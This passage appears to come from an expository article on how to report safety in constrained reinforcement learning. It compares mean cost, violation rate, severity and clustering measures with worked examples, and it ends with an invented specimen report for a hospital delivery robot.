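The choice of figure can change which policy looks better. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, each costly step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 25. Policy A has 100 costly steps in one episode out of ten and none in the others, while policy B has 20 in every episode.

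| What counts | Used by | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes with a total cost over budget | *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 0% |
| Episodes with any cost | Wang and colleagues | 10% | 100% |
| Steps with a cost | *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* | 1% | 2% |
| Epochs with a mean episode cost over budget | *CSPO* | 0% | 0% |

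The last row assumes that each epoch contains many episodes. It is zero for both policies because this "frequency", like expected cost, doesn't capture how cost varies between episodes.

Measures of severity have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues define "violation magnitude" as the average overshoot among violating episodes. For TRPO-Lagrangian on the RacecarGoal task, one of their tables gives a violation rate of 87.3%, a magnitude of 37.4 and an average cost of 61.5. With a cost limit of 25, that definition implies that violating episodes cost 62.4 on average and the others at most 25, so the overall average could be no higher than about 57.6, which is below the reported 61.5. The figures make sense if the magnitude is averaged over all episodes, which would make it the excess cost.

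### When costs pool

For some purposes the expected cost is all that matters. An operator might run 1,000 delivery robots and pay one electricity bill for all of them. Each day, every robot has a 10% chance of using 100 units of energy and otherwise uses almost none, and the operator has budgeted 25 units per robot. About 100 robots exceed that amount each day, but the fleet uses only about 10,000 units, give or take 950, against a total budget of 25,000. Limiting each robot to 25 units would keep the robots off the long routes without protecting anyone. The expected cost is also enough when the cost is money, since savings in one place can cover overspending in another.

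Pooling works here because the robots' costs are independent. If cold weather made every robot use 100 units on the same day, one day in ten, the expected bill would still be 10,000, but the actual bill would sometimes be 100,000. Pooling also requires the robots to share a budget, such as an energy bill. If the budget is the charge in each robot's battery, a stranded robot can't use what another has saved.

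Suppose each run is one patient on an automatic infusion pump, and the cost is the number of minutes the patient's blood pressure spends outside a safe range. One patient's pressure staying in range all night does not reduce the harm to another whose pressure is out of range for hours. If the hospital reports only the mean, patients can't tell how likely they are to be out of range for hours, which is what each would most want to know.

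Expected cost measures total harm if every minute out of range does the same damage, and a hospital that wants to reduce total harm then has good reason to reduce expected cost. It doesn't measure total harm if the first 25 minutes are harmless and later ones cause injury. In that case, a treatment that gives 90% of patients no minutes out of range and 10% of them 100 minutes has a lower expected cost than one that gives everyone 20, although only the first injures anybody.

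A per-run limit can also wrongly combine harms to different people. If a robot hits 24 people once each in an episode, the episode is within a budget of 25 collisions, but that doesn't help any of them. Here the mean number of collisions is a good measure of how many people the robots hit, and a limit meant to protect individuals has to apply to each person, or to any collision at all.

### What the pair omits

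Neither figure includes the return, and an agent that does nothing is usually safe. In DarkRoom, another task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. CDT had the lowest mean cost of the three methods (2.14) and the lowest violation rate (10.8%), but its return was only 0.01, compared with 0.83 for A-Lag and 0.89 for Safe AD, because it never learned to find the goal. An earlier version of Safe AD incurred no cost in any HalfCheetah episode, but its return was negative in every one.

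Reporting the return exposes an idle agent, but it doesn't correct the safety figures of an agent that is merely less active. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides violations by the number of times a safety rule applied. For example, one rule applies whenever a robot picks up an object and requires it to keep a stable grip until release. A robot that picks up 100 objects and loses its grip on five has more violations than one that picks up four and loses its grip on one, but its rate per grasp is 5% instead of 25%. In the paper's tests of seven robot policies on simulated household tasks, a higher success rate didn't always mean safer behaviour, and some successful attempts contained violations. The rate can give a robot too little credit for avoiding risky situations, so the raw count is still worth reporting next to it.

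The two figures show little about severity beyond the bound of $m/p$, which is often loose. Excess cost and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes each provide some of the missing information. Neither can distinguish a light touch from a crushing impact if the cost function assigns both a cost of 1.

Nor do the two figures show how costs cluster in time. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths through a forbidden zone with a similar total cost. One has eight costly steps in a row, while the other never has more than three. They argue that a long violation does more harm than several brief ones, and that brief contact with the edge of the zone teaches the agent more about where the edge is. Their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, starts from the longest stretch of costly steps in each episode, $d_\tau^{\max}$, divided by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. It takes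 the highest value in each batch of episodes $D$ and averages over batches:

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right] .$$

They designed it for training and calculate it separately for the first, middle and last third, because most exploration happens early.

The measure is awkward because one safe step in the middle of 40 costly ones halves the result, and because the maximum tends to grow with the number of episodes in a batch. Eckel and colleagues' settings give at least ten episodes per epoch for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO but only one for the methods based on SAC. If each epoch is one batch, identical behaviour would give TRPO-Lagrangian a worse result than SAC-Lagrangian. For a finished policy, it is simpler to report the longest stretch in each test episode and leave out the maximum over batches.

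Clustering of violations matters most when conditions change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the highest violation rate in any window of 1,000 steps. If a run of 100,000 steps contains 500 violations, all within one such window, the overall rate is 0.5% and the peak is 50%. The paper also compares the first 1,000 steps after each change with steps 3,000 to 5,000, which distinguishes an agent that adjusts slowly from one that never adjusts. These figures cover only the changes that the tester included, so a policy that complies on both measures in dry weather may fail both in the rain.

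Both figures depend on the cost function, so a harm it leaves out affects neither. In the Push task that Zhang and colleagues use, a robot pushes a box past hazards and a pillar, but hitting the pillar adds no cost. A robot that rammed the pillar in every episode could have a mean cost and a violation rate of zero. Other harms depend on the order of events. One rule in *SafeManip* forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching a clean bowl until the robot has been sanitised. Each contact is harmless alone, so a cost based only on present positions and movements would not reflect the contamination.

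### A specimen report

The policy below is invented. It controls a robot that delivers supplies in a hospital, and the hospital wants a mean cost of at most 25 and a violation rate of at most 5%.

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Policy | One trained policy, tested exactly as it will run |
| Cost and budget | 1 for each step within half a metre of a person; 25 per episode |
| Test | 1,000 independent episodes of 1,000 steps, 800 by day and 200 during evening visiting hours, as in normal use |
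| Deliveries completed | 93% |
| Mean cost | 13.6 (95% interval 12.2 to 14.9) |
| Violation rate (complete test episodes over budget) | 6.0% (95% interval 4.6% to 7.7%) |
| Excess cost | 3.6, an average of 60 per violating episode |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 60 |
| Longest stretch of costly steps | 41 |
| Daytime | Mean cost 9.5, violation rate 1.5% |
| Evening | Mean cost 30.0, violation rate 24% |
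| Not covered | Contact with furniture, faulty sensors, children's wards |

The overall mean cost is within budget, but the test doesn't show that the violation rate is at most 5%. Of the 60 violations, 48 occurred in the evening, when even the mean cost is over budget. Until the hospital has a better policy for visiting hours, it should use the robot only during the day, when the upper end of the interval for the violation rate is 2.6%.
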